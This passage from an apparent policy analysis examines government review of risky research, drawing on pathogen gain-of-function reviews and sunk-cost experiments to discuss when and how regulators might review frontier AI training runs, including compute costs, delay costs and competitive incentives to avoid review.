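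Other federal rules did not fill the gap. The list of specially regulated pathogens included hybrids of the Covid-19 virus and the original SARS virus, but not hybrids of two Covid-19 strains. According to GAO, officials added the SARS hybrids in 2021 after someone at a research institution voluntarily told them about a planned experiment. That disclosure improved the rules, but it also showed other institutions that volunteering information could bring more regulation.

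Nothing in the public exchange suggests that Boston University used its own money to avoid a long wait. The university argued that the rules did not apply, and a 30-day deadline would have made no difference to a project that nobody submitted for review. Slow reviews may still push other scientists towards private money, but White House officials could not tell GAO how much ePPP research is privately funded. Some scientists also told The New York Times that the pressure on such studies was driving research to countries with weaker safety practices, though the article names no project that moved.

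### Effects on low-risk research

The rules also disrupted work that few people would call dangerous. Christopher Brooke, a virologist at the University of Illinois, told Undark that funders had put one of his grants on hold for a few months even though it involved a low-risk influenza strain. Andrew Pekosz of Johns Hopkins University had to stop all his laboratory work on seasonal influenza. He had not proposed to make a new virus and suspected that grant reviewers had misunderstood the project.

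Seema Lakdawala had cut back on research with dangerous pathogens when she started her own laboratory at the University of Pittsburgh in 2015. Two years later, she received a shipment of weakened bird flu viruses. University safety officers insisted that the viruses were specially regulated pathogens and brought police to confiscate them. The FBI called, and Lakdawala hired a lawyer. She said the university eventually accepted that the viruses were not dangerous. The university said it had followed the appropriate procedures and consulted federal regulators.

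These disruptions mostly began with someone misjudging the risk, or with administrators who would rather be too strict than too lenient. The length of the delay then determined how much the mistake disrupted research. If Brooke's funder had established within two days that the strain was low-risk, Brooke would have had little to complain about.

Trainees have less protection against such mistakes than established scientists, because a doctoral student may have only one project, while the head of a large laboratory can usually turn to another. Lowen described students who choose a research path and, two or three years later, run into obstacles because enforcement has changed or pathogen research has had bad press. They may no longer know whether they can publish their results.

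### Weighing the evidence

Most of this evidence comes from interviews with scientists whose careers depended on the outcome. Some spoke anonymously, and reporters could not always check their accounts with the government. The anonymous applicants in The New York Times and Undark describe such similar proposals that they may well be the same person. If so, two prominent accounts of slow review describe the same case.

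Nobody can count the shelved projects. Comparing the number of risky proposals before and after 2017 would not show how many there were, because the earlier funding pause, the pandemic and the political fight over the virus's origins also affected what scientists proposed. Erbelding said the vetting process had not changed since 2017, and that a rise in virology proposals during the pandemic may have made it seem slower.

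Even a large fall in risky proposals could be good news. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist who has long questioned these experiments, said he could not complain if "legitimate political criticism" influenced agencies spending public money. But delay is a poor way to discourage dangerous research, because whether applicants can wait depends on their finances and careers, not on the experiment's risk. A well-funded laboratory can wait two years to do something dangerous, while a young scientist with a fairly safe project near the boundary may give up.

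Virologists argue that the lost knowledge matters. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins, told Schmidt that no other experiments could have shown that H5N1 can spread through the air between mammals. Of the eight experts GAO interviewed for its 2026 audit, seven agreed that gain-of-function research of concern had advanced knowledge of pathogens. They split evenly on whether it had helped to produce vaccines and treatments, which makes it difficult to judge the value of the abandoned experiments.

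Ebright thinks the real problem is that the government reviewed too little. In 2021, he pointed out that the public record showed only two P3CO reviews, both of projects left over from before 2017, and concluded that NIH was nullifying the policy by not flagging new work. The later total of four does little to weaken his point. The inspector general did not go as far but recommended that NIH check whether NIAID's staff were erring on the side of inclusion, as their instructions required.

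Some of the missing cases could be projects that scientists shelved, as the virologists say, and others could be projects that funders didn't refer because they read the definition narrowly. A deadline might bring back scientists who gave up because of the wait, but it would not make a funder refer a project it had already decided was outside the rules.

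## Why reviewers lean toward approving work already begun

HHS designed P3CO review for research that had not started, but two of the four projects it covered already had awards, and the SARS-CoV-2 team had built its virus before applying. Reviewers of AI models will often be in a similar position, because most of the reviews governments set up in 2026 take place after the developer has paid for training.

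Reviewers are likely to be more lenient once work has begun, for two reasons. People are reluctant to abandon a project that has already consumed a lot of money, even when they should. Finishing a project also costs less than starting one, which is a good reason to let it continue. A reviewer can easily confuse the two reasons because both favor approval.

### Experiments on sunk costs

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked students to imagine running an airline company that had spent $10 million developing a plane invisible to radar. When the project was 90% complete, a rival began selling a similar plane that was faster and far more economical. Of 48 students, 41 (85%) said they would spend the last 10% of the budget. Other students read about the same rival, but their company had spent nothing on such a plane, and an employee suggested putting its last $1 million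 of research money into one. Only 10 of 60 (17%) agreed.

Two more groups read the same stories and estimated the plane's chance of financial success. Their estimates averaged 41% when money had already been spent and 34% when it had not. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether optimism made people continue or people became optimistic to justify continuing. Either way, a reviewer might overrate a project because of the money already spent, even without mentioning that money.

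The comparison is flawed because students in the first group could get a $10 million plane for another $1 million, while those in the second would get only a $1 million plane for the same money. Arkes and Blumer tried to fix this by asking another group whether to spend $10 million on a $10 million plane, and again 10 of 60 agreed. But no group without a sunk cost was offered a nearly finished plane for $1 million. Some of the first group may therefore have been responding sensibly to the low remaining cost, although the rival's plane was so much better that finishing was probably still a mistake.

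In a field experiment, Arkes and Blumer randomly gave some buyers of $15 theatre season tickets a discount of $2 or $7. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.1 tickets on average, compared with 3.3 in each discount group. The groups had fewer than 20 people each, the difference was only just statistically significant, and it disappeared in the second half of the season.

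Arkes and Blumer thought people continue mainly because stopping would mean admitting they had wasted money. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste*, a replication of later work by Arkes, gives this some support. It reproduced two of three earlier results, and in one of those two scenarios participants rated minimising waste as their most important reason.

Barry Staw ran the other famous experiment, on responsibility, in 1976. Some participants imagined choosing which of two product lines should get extra money, while others read that somebody else had chosen. They all then learned how both lines had done over the next five years and divided another $20 million between the two. Staw found that people gave far more to a failing line if they had chosen it themselves, which psychologists call escalation of commitment.

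Later researchers have struggled to reproduce Staw's result. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated the experiment with 365 Polish speakers, about 50% more than in the original. Their participants gave more money to whichever line was doing well, regardless of who had made the first choice. The researchers left out a step in which participants who had made that choice briefly justified it, and this omission may have made them feel less committed to it. But Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), in *Escalation bias*, had also found little sign of the effect in seven comparisons involving marketing decisions. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one failure and one mixed result. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*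 (2025) reports partial support.

The evidence for a sunk-cost effect in general is better. Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014) combined 100 samples in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* and found an average effect of about half a standard deviation. For decisions about whether to continue a project, the effect was 0.44 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, this means that a random person with a high sunk cost would be keener to continue than one with a low sunk cost about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if sunk costs had no effect. Results varied widely between studies.

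Roth and colleagues also report two findings that are discouraging for anyone designing a review. Familiarity with economics gave no significant protection against the sunk cost effect, and the effect on decisions about continuing a project was larger when a long time had passed since the first investment. Arkes and Blumer had also found that economics students who had recently studied sunk costs did no better than psychology students who had never taken an economics course.

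Most of these experiments used hypothetical choices. *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* describes the evidence from actual behaviour as "limited and inconsistent". In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) report an experiment with a real choice. People worked to earn a lottery and were then offered a plainly better one in exchange, but 23% kept the worse lottery. Attachment to something they already owned explained only about a third of the effect. The effect is less certain for sunk effort than for sunk money. Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) describe a debate over whether mental effort reliably produces it, after several direct replications failed.

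### Reviewers who did not spend the money

Sunk costs can influence even an outside reviewer, who has not spent the money and does not have to defend the decision to spend it. Handing the approval decision to somebody else therefore may not solve the problem.

Arkes and Blumer tested this by rewriting the aircraft question so that students judged a company called Acme instead of imagining they ran one. When Acme had already invested $10 million, 37 of 58 students (64%) thought it should finish its plane. When it had invested nothing, only 2 of 37 (5%) thought it should start. The gap was 58 percentage points, compared with 69 when students imagined running the company. Judging another company's decision seems to have weakened the effect a little, though the flaw in the original comparison affects this version too. In a separate question about ski trips, whether people had paid for the trips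 or won them made no clear difference.

In eight experiments with 6,076 people, Olivola's *The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect* (2018) found that participants changed their choices because of what someone else had spent. In one scenario, described by Białek and colleagues, people were more willing to keep eating a bland cake because another person had put time, effort and money into it. The effect was no stronger when participants were close to the other person, or when that person could see the result. A company's spending might therefore influence a reviewer who knows no one at the company and has not heard from its lobbyists.

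Independent reviewers may still be worth having. In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions for the Management of Escalation*, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon studied a working organisation instead of students and found conditional support for giving the later decision to someone who had not made the first one.

Officials also have reputations to protect. In experiments with 2,754 American adults, Umphres (2020) found that observers rated decision makers as more competent, warm and confident if they continued a project after an earlier investment. Without an earlier investment, observers preferred those who did not go ahead. An official who stops an expensive project may therefore look worse than one who lets it finish, even if stopping was right.

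Politicians make the sunk-cost argument in public. In 1981, when Congress was considering whether to keep funding the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, Senator Denton said that ending a project after investing $1.1 billion would be "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". Arkes and Blumer acknowledge that the waterway's supporters may have had other motives, but the supporters presumably chose this argument because they expected it to persuade people.

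It is unclear how far these findings apply to safety reviews. In the aircraft and product-line experiments, the worst possible outcome was that a company wasted more money. A safety reviewer has to consider harm to outsiders and could be blamed for a disaster. This is a strong reason to refuse, and the students in those experiments did not have it. Sunk costs probably influence reviewers somewhat, but these experiments don't measure how much.

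### When leniency makes sense

Let *B* be the benefit of the finished project, *R* the remaining cost, *H* the harm it would do if it proved dangerous and *p* the probability of that harm. If the reviewer stops the project, there are no further gains or losses. If the reviewer lets it continue, the expected gain is *B* − *R* − *pH*. Approval is therefore the better choice when

*p* < (*B* − *R*) / *H*.

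This is the rule from the first section in a different form. There, *B* was the benefit after costs and *H* was the harm after subtracting any benefit. Here both exclude the remaining cost, which makes it easier to see what happens as a project progresses.

Suppose a training run costs $500 million in total, the model would bring $2 billion in benefits, and the harm if things went wrong would be $20 billion. The table shows the highest probability of harm a reviewer should accept at each stage. The last column shows the limit for a reviewer who makes the sunk-cost mistake of counting money already spent as a loss that approval would avoid.

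| Budget spent | Remaining cost | Correct limit | Limit with the sunk-cost mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $500 million | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Half | $250 million | 8.75% | 10% |
| 80% | $100 million | 9.5% | 11.5% |
| All | $0 | 10% | 12.5% |

A reviewer who makes the sunk-cost mistake double-counts money already spent. Counting it once is correct, because nobody has to spend it again. The mistake is to count it a second time because refusing approval would seem to waste it. Only half of the rise from 7.5% to 12.5% comes from this mistake.

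Even a reviewer who reasons perfectly is therefore more lenient later on. If a project has a 9% chance of causing the harm, the expected harm is $1.8 billion. Before the project starts, its benefit after costs is $1.5 billion, so the reviewer should refuse. Once the company has spent the whole budget, the benefit still to come is $2 billion, so the reviewer should approve, even though nobody has learned anything new about the danger. Approval is the right decision by then, but it leaves society with an expected loss of $300 million that an early refusal would have avoided.

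Later review can still be better in some cases, because a finished model can be tested. Suppose training itself is harmless and a perfect test at the end would reveal whether the model is dangerous. The 9% project would then be worth starting, because a 91% chance of the $2 billion benefit gives an expected gain of about $1.3 billion after training costs. Starting would be slightly better than refusing even if the test caught only one dangerous model in five, with no false alarms. But this works only if the reviewer is prepared to refuse a finished model that fails the test.

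The effect of spending also depends on the project's value. If the model in the example were worth only $600 million, the correct limit would rise sixfold, from 0.5% before training to 3% afterwards. If the model were worth $20 billion and the possible harm were $200 billion, the limit would rise only from 9.75% to 10%, and the sunk-cost mistake would add just another quarter of a percentage point. When a company expects a model to be worth many times its training cost, the pressure to approve comes mainly from the benefit that refusal would give up, and much less from the money spent on training.

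Reviewers of such models should therefore worry most about the estimate of *B*, which will usually come from the company. Some of the revenue it expects may be money customers would otherwise have paid a rival, which is no gain to society. The estimate may also rise as the company spends more. The students who had already invested in the radar-proof plane rated its chances about a fifth higher than the others. If a reviewer overestimated the $2 billion benefit by the same proportion, the limit for a finished model would rise from 10% to about 12%, almost as much as if the reviewer had made the sunk-cost mistake directly.

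### Spending before asking

A developer who understands this has a reason to spend the money before asking for permission. Suppose the company in the example would receive the whole $2 billion benefit while the harm would fall on other people. If it asks permission for the 9% project before training, the reviewer refuses and it earns nothing, whereas if it trains the model first, the reviewer approves and it makes $1.5 billion. Even if the company were unsure of approval, it would profit on average by training first as long as the chance of refusal was below 75%.

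A company could also make its costs unrecoverable before training begins, for instance by buying nonrefundable chip time in advance. A careful reviewer would check whether the company could use the chips for something else. If it could, the value of that other use still counts toward the remaining cost, and paying early should not make approval easier.

Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who described this strategy in 1981. He said the trick was to get more plants under construction before opponents could challenge their licences. By then there would be "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground" and no sane person would stop the industry. Arkes and Blumer call this reasoning irrational, which is only partly fair. Finishing a half-built plant costs less than building a new one, so even a regulator who ignored sunk costs might let it go ahead. The quotation shows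 that one executive had thought of the strategy, but not how often companies used it.

The regulator could announce that it will apply the 7.5% limit at every stage, however much a company has spent, but the company may not believe it. Once the 9% model is fully trained and under review, refusing it means giving up an expected gain of $200 million. A regulator that considers only the case in front of it will approve the model, and the company can predict this. Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent, because the regulator has good reason to announce it but also to abandon it later.

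A regulator that expects similar applications has more reason to keep its word. Refusing the 9% model costs society $200 million, but each similar project that the refusal deters saves $300 million, so refusal is worthwhile if it deters even one. The regulator must be willing to accept a visible loss now for the less visible benefit of deterring later projects. It must also see enough cases to build a reputation, and the P3CO group saw too few.

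### The 2012 bird flu papers

In pathogen research, the best-known decision about finished work was whether to publish the two H5N1 papers that began the gain-of-function debate. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity first recommended publishing them with some details removed. In early 2012, officials called its members to a meeting in Maryland and gave them new drafts. According to Undark, a foreign government considered one draft too risky to send by post or email. Partial publication was no longer an option, so the board had to choose between full publication and none. It voted to publish both papers in full.

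The experiments were already finished when the board made its first recommendation, so their completion can't explain why it later changed its mind, even though this looks like a case of reviewers giving in once the work was done. By then the board was looking at different drafts, and the compromise it had first proposed was no longer available. It had never recommended suppressing the papers altogether.

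There were also substantive arguments for publication. Michael Imperiale, a member of the board, told Undark that he had found the public-health case for sharing the results compelling. He had considered, among other things, whether the data would help officials watch for dangerous viruses in nature. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, one of the scientists behind the experiments, later argued that the work had shown the need for stockpiles of bird flu vaccine.

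Marc Lipsitch was less convinced that such findings were useful. He pointed to a mutation that had crippled a common flu strain in the laboratory but later gave the same strain an advantage as it evolved in the wild. Laboratory results like this could be outdated or misleading by the time they were published.

The people who argued for publication at the meeting included Francis Collins, then director of NIH, and Anthony Fauci, whose office had funded the research. They were in much the same position as the participants in Staw's experiment who had made the first investment themselves. They may have been right, but the board, which had not funded the work, was hearing from people who had. Imperiale did not mention wasted money in his account. He remembered being exhausted afterwards and wondering, "what if something bad does happen?" This is one member's recollection after 12 years, so it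 can't rule out other influences on the vote.

By 2012, the board could no longer prevent an accident during the original experiments, only reduce the chance that somebody would misuse or repeat them. In the formula, *H* should include only the harm that a refusal could still prevent, which may be much less than the total late in a project.

The same is true of AI models. Suppose a quarter of the $20 billion harm would come from theft or from the company's own use of the model, which blocking its release would not prevent. Refusal could then prevent only $15 billion of harm, and the correct limit for a finished model rises to 13.3%, higher than the limit used by the reviewer in the table who makes the sunk-cost mistake. The case for blocking release weakens as more of the danger comes from simply having the model, unless the regulator can also make the company secure or delete it.

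### The four P3CO decisions

Of the four projects in the P3CO record, only the two with earlier awards received money for ePPP work, which seems to fit the idea that reviewers favour existing projects. But this could easily be chance, since two projects picked at random from the four would be those two one time in six.

The reviewers may not have made the distinction at all. If GAO's account of the disputed 2019 case is right, the group accepted three of four projects. If it had chosen the one to reject at random, there would have been an even chance that the rejected project had no earlier award.

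The two successful projects also differed from the others in ways unrelated to sunk costs. ASPR says their awards were of a type that let the funder add special terms and manage risks, which made it easier to approve them with conditions. The group also considered them before the pandemic, when this research was less controversial.

The scientists had also spent the funding pause on other research, so the remaining cost of the original experiments was probably still high. If an earlier commitment influenced the reviewers, it was probably the promise of funding and the long wait, which are not quite the same as a half-finished training run.

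If the proposal refused in 2024 was the SARS-CoV-2 one, the refusal is evidence against a general bias towards work already begun, because the team had already made and tested its virus. However, most of what the team had put into the review was effort, which may have less influence than money. Its earlier experiments also left less for a further grant to discover.

Delay can also count against a project, as it did in that case. In the training example, the correct limit after 80% of the spending is 9.5%. If a slow review reduced the benefit from $2 billion to $1.6 billion, the limit would fall back to 7.5%, where it was before any of the money was spent.

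The effect of a delay therefore depends largely on whether the applicant can keep working during the review. The P3CO applicants could not use the requested money while they waited, so the cost of the proposed work stayed roughly the same as its results became less useful. If a company kept training, its remaining cost would fall every week, and its model would become harder to refuse unless the delay reduced the model's benefit by more than the company spent.

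## What is spent at each stage of a training run, and what delay costs

The $500 million training run in the previous section's example is in the right range for the most expensive runs. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI spending. By these estimates, the most expensive run as of July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The estimates cover electricity and the share of the chips' price that the run uses up, but not salaries or earlier experiments.

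A delay can cost much more or much less than the run itself, depending mainly on whether the company can use its chips for something else and how much its customers want the new model.

### The run, the research and the cluster

Companies do most of their research computing outside the final run that produces a released model. Before that run, researchers experiment at various sizes, generate artificial data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, including about $500 million on the final runs of released models. At the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax, final runs took about 12% and 23% of research computing. The MiniMax share falls to about 12% without one family of video models, whose cost is especially uncertain.

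When a regulator refuses to approve a model, most of the money wasted is what the company spent on the final training run. The company can use what it learned from experiments in its next model, so blocking one of OpenAI's 2024 models would not have wasted the other $4.5 billion OpenAI spent on research. A company might still count some of that research as a cost of the blocked model, and reviewers should be wary of any figure that includes it.

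*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) gives the best breakdown of costs into chips, power and staff, but it covers just a few models from 2023 and earlier. Counting experiments as well as the final run, hardware made up 47–64% of the cost, staff 29–49% and energy 2–6%. More recent accounts are less detailed. Epoch AI, for example, could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses.

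The shares may have changed a lot since then, because spending on computing capacity (compute) has grown quickly. Anthropic spent $433 million on it in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. These totals include the cost of running finished models for customers.

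Companies commit much more money to clusters than to any single run, and they sign for them years ahead. By June 2026, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Some of its power contracts run for 20 years. By November, its total commitments had reached $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That money will pay for many training runs and for serving customers.

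Training runs are also getting longer, by a factor of about 1.4 each year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* projects that frontier runs could last a year by around 2029, with a plausible range of 2026 to 2036. Working backwards from 2029 at that rate gives four to five months for a frontier run in 2026. Epoch AI has also estimated the longest a run can usefully last. Because chips and training methods keep improving, a company planning a run longer than that would do better to start later, and would finish sooner.

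### Five points for a review

A regulator could step in before the company commits to a cluster, or at any of four later points:

| Review point | Already spent | What a reviewer can know | What a refusal would waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cluster is committed | Planning and earlier research | The cluster's size and security, and the company's record | Very little |
| Before pretraining | Cluster contracts and most small experiments | The planned data and computation, and forecasts from smaller models | Preparation for this model, plus any chip time with no other use |
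| At checkpoints during pretraining | Part of the run | Tests of a partly trained model, and whether the forecasts are holding | Chip time and power used so far, minus anything the company can salvage |
| Before internal use | Pretraining and most post-training | Tests of a nearly finished model | Most of the run, and the model's value to the company's own research |
| Before release | The whole run | Full test results and experience from internal use | Income from customers, though the company may keep using the model |

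A reviewer has the most leverage before the company commits to a cluster, but at that point there is hardly anything to review, because the company may not have decided which models it will train there. The reviewer could judge how much compute the company should have, but not whether a particular model is safe.

Just before pretraining, the reviewer can at least examine a plan, but forecasts from small models may miss a dangerous skill that appears only in the full-size model.

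Companies save copies of a partly trained model, called checkpoints, in case something breaks, so a reviewer could test one without stopping the run. If a checkpoint could already help somebody make a biological weapon, the finished model probably could too. Not finding that ability would be only weak evidence that the finished model will lack it, because the model would still have to go through the rest of pretraining and all of post-training.

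Refusing internal use of the model could cost the company much more than the training run did. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A company with that plan might give up public release more readily than internal use.

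A rough example shows what better evidence is worth. Suppose a company writes off a $10 billion cluster evenly over four years, or about $6.8 million a day. A 120-day run then uses about $820 million of chip time. Suppose also that each finished model brings $2 billion in benefits, or about $1.2 billion after that cost, and that ten of 100 proposed runs would produce dangerous models. A reviewer who decides before pretraining stops all ten but also wrongly refuses ten harmless runs. A reviewer who waits for test results from day 30 stops the same ten and wrongly refuses only five.

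The later reviewer saves five harmless models, worth $6 billion in total. The 15 refused runs waste $3.1 billion of chip time, about $205 million each, so waiting is worthwhile if the partly trained models do no harm in the meantime. If the same test results were available only on day 90, the refused runs would waste $9.2 billion, and the regulator would do better to decide before pretraining. A late review therefore has to be much more accurate than an early one to justify its cost.

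### The cost of idle chips

If the same $10 billion cluster stood idle for 60 days while a regulator considered the application, the company would lose about $411 million. Training for 60 days and then deleting the model would waste the same amount of chip time.

The figure depends on how long the chips stay useful. Over five years, the length of the leases Anthropic has signed for its own data centres (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*), the loss would be $329 million. The loss also depends on the size of the cluster, and $10 billion is modest by 2026 standards. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Elon Musk's SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity it has ordered is available. Sixty days of that rent is about $6 billion, although delaying one training run would not idle all the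 rented capacity.

Power adds relatively little to the cost. Cottier and colleagues estimated that energy cost at most about an eighth as much as hardware, which would be less than $1 million a day for this cluster. Idle chips draw less electricity, though the company may have to pay for some of the power anyway.

Staff could be a much larger expense. In the same estimates, they cost from about half as much as the hardware to slightly more, which here would mean $3 million to $7 million a day. But while a run is on hold, researchers can analyse earlier experiments, improve the safety tests or work on another model, so only part of their pay is a cost of the delay.

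### Putting the chips to other work

The company can avoid much of the hardware loss if it has another use for the chips. If it moves 80% of the capacity to equally valuable work, a 60-day delay costs about $82 million instead of $411 million. If that work is only half as valuable as the training run, the delay costs about $247 million.

In 2026, a large AI company could probably find enough work for chips left idle by a training run on hold. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) reports that even with record investment, the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5 billion in the third quarter on short-term compute, which cost significantly more than the capacity it had booked years ahead. If one of its training runs had been on hold, Anthropic could have moved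 some customers onto the idle chips and rented less short-term compute.

Anthropic also has the software to do this. According to Forlini, the company spent years building a system that assigns work to different kinds of chips at different cloud providers. Any spare capacity could go to research experiments.

A company that cannot use the chips itself may be able to rent them out. Willison (2026) quotes a filing in which SpaceX says that Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay it $1.25 billion a month for capacity in Colossus and Colossus II, clusters built to train SpaceX's own Grok models. There are also tenants beyond the best-resourced frontier developers, which by Epoch AI's estimate together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

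Some of the chips' value would still be lost. The chips in a training cluster have faster connections than a company needs for answering customers' questions. Small experiments also leave chips idle more often, because of failed jobs, debugging and gaps between runs. And a company that moves customers onto the cluster for 60 days then has to find capacity for them elsewhere.

That last problem is much worse if nobody knows when the review will end, because the company has to keep the chips free or risk not having them when approval comes.

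Contracts mostly let a company use its chips for something else but prevent it from handing them back. By Zinner's account, Anthropic must pay Microsoft, Google and Amazon minimum amounts "regardless of actual usage", about $270 billion in total under the terms disclosed in October. It can end those agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach. The SpaceXAI agreements are looser, but neither side can cancel during an initial period, and after that they require 90 days' notice. Even a company with that contract would have to keep paying throughout a 60-day review. It could reduce its loss only by finding other work for the chips, or by subletting them if the supplier allowed it.

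So 80% seems a reasonable assumption for a company with many customers and a shortage of compute, but far too optimistic for one with few customers that had built a cluster for a single run. The shortage may not last. In October 2026, shares in three AI cloud companies fell by more than 30% as investors compared spending on AI infrastructure with revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). If demand fell, it would be harder to find other work for idle chips, but the company would lose less by leaving them idle.

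Redeployment has a drawback for the regulator as well. If the company uses the chips for experiments, it may learn how to build an even more capable model, in which case the review would delay one model but speed up the next.

### Lost revenue and lead

For a company with a large business, the biggest cost of delay is probably the income it would have earned from the new model. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That is about $222 million a day, so a $500 million training run costs little more than two days' revenue.

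If a new model would raise that revenue by 10%, each day of delay would cost the company $22 million in sales. A 60-day delay would cost $1.3 billion, more than three times the loss from leaving the $10 billion cluster idle. Not all of this would be profit. Forlini calculates that Anthropic made a little over two dollars in revenue for every dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026. If the same ratio held for the extra sales, the company would lose a bit over $650 million after paying for compute but before other expenses.

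The 10% is only an assumption, and a company could lose much more by falling behind its rivals. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter of 2026, after growing by 144% in the second. Mowshowitz thinks the slowdown was partly because Anthropic's models had lost ground to those of OpenAI and others, but he also mentions a problem with how one model handled customers' data and a possible seasonal dip. With several possible explanations, we can't tell from this one quarter how much revenue a company loses by falling behind.

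Kahn (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who can reduce their usage or cancel with little or no notice. Customers who leave during a delay can return just as easily when the model is released, unless they have rebuilt their products around a rival's model.

A training run that starts later may take less time. If better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, a company that waits 60 days would need about a sixth less computation. A 120-day run would then take only 100 days and finish 40 days late instead of 60. But to get this saving, the company would have to change the training plan while the regulator was reviewing it, and the regulator might then want to restart the review.

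### A 60-day review and the release cycle

In early 2025, xAI's Grok 3 became the first model in Epoch AI's data to use more than 10²⁶ operations in training, the common threshold for extra scrutiny. Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, or one every three and a half weeks on average. At that rate, a company could expect two or three other models to appear during a 60-day review, and probably more by late 2026 because the pace was increasing.

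The gaps between one company's own models are longer. If the five leading US developers had made all 30 models, each would have released one about every four months, and 60 days would be half the usual gap. The actual gap is probably longer, because other companies made some of the 30. A 60-day review would therefore put a model well behind schedule but would rarely make it obsolete before release. Anthropic chose a delay of similar length when it postponed one model's pretraining by at least six weeks.

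If every run needed a 60-day review, the delays would not have to add up from one run to the next. A company that trains one model after another could submit its next plan while the current model was still training, and have an answer by the time the chips were free. It would release models as often as before and leave no hardware idle, but it would have to settle each design 60 days earlier, without the results of its latest experiments.

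This works only if the company can rely on the 60 days.

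## Competitors, investors and the incentive to avoid review

Even a company that trusts a 60-day review deadline needs to know whether its rivals will have to wait too. A developer two months ahead of its nearest rival would lose its whole lead in a 60-day review that applied to nobody else, but would keep it if the rival had to wait as long.

### A delay for one and a delay for all

In the previous section's example, a new model adds 10% to Anthropic's revenue of about $222 million a day, so a 60-day delay costs $1.3 billion in sales. The company loses that money whether or not its rivals wait. If it waits alone, it may also lose existing customers. If customers worth 5% of its revenue move to a rival with a better model and stay away for a year, that costs another $4 billion, three times as much as the delay.

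It is hard to know how many customers would leave. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst note for investors, puts the half-life of a lead on benchmarks at six to 12 months but argues that switching costs don't fade in the same way. Many businesses have built Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into the systems they use to test and release software, and would not easily replace it even if a rival had a better model. That should protect Anthropic during a short delay, but for the same reason any customers who did leave would be slow to come back.

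Suppose two equally strong companies must each decide whether to accept a voluntary review. Review costs a company $1.3 billion, and a company that accepts it alone also loses $4 billion of business to the other. Each unreviewed model costs each company an expected $2 billion, because an accident would bring lawsuits and emergency rules for the whole industry. The table shows the outcomes for one of the companies.

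| | Rival accepts review | Rival avoids review |
|---|---|---|
| Company accepts review | Loses $1.3 billion | Loses $7.3 billion |
| Company avoids review | Gains $2 billion | Loses $4 billion |

Whatever the rival does, the company is $3.3 billion better off avoiding review. The rival faces the same choice, so both avoid review and lose $4 billion each, although each would lose only $1.3 billion if both accepted it. Because of this prisoner's dilemma, a developer can sincerely ask for a law that makes both companies accept review, even if it would not accept review alone.

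In this example, the result changes if caution brings a company goodwill from customers, staff or investors worth more than $3.3 billion. Amodei thinks such effects are strong, at least in recruitment. He writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks new recruits to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

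Mowshowitz likes this idea but suspects that some applicants mention a practice mainly to show they would fit in at Anthropic, which could mislead other companies about its importance. His larger objection is that Anthropic's efforts to stay ahead also push its rivals to race. Amodei concedes that a company can set an example without leading, though he thinks doing so is less effective.

The State of AI, citing a Wall Street Journal interview, describes a departing researcher named Coxon, who had joined Anthropic for its reputation on safety. Coxon called the safety work there sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving.

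### How far apart the developers are

In an essay excerpted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei writes that the leading US companies are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than six to 12 months. He was explaining why a six-week delay was a real sacrifice, so he had a reason to make the gaps sound small. But his estimate is consistent with PitchBook's and with Anthropic's loss of ground to OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026.

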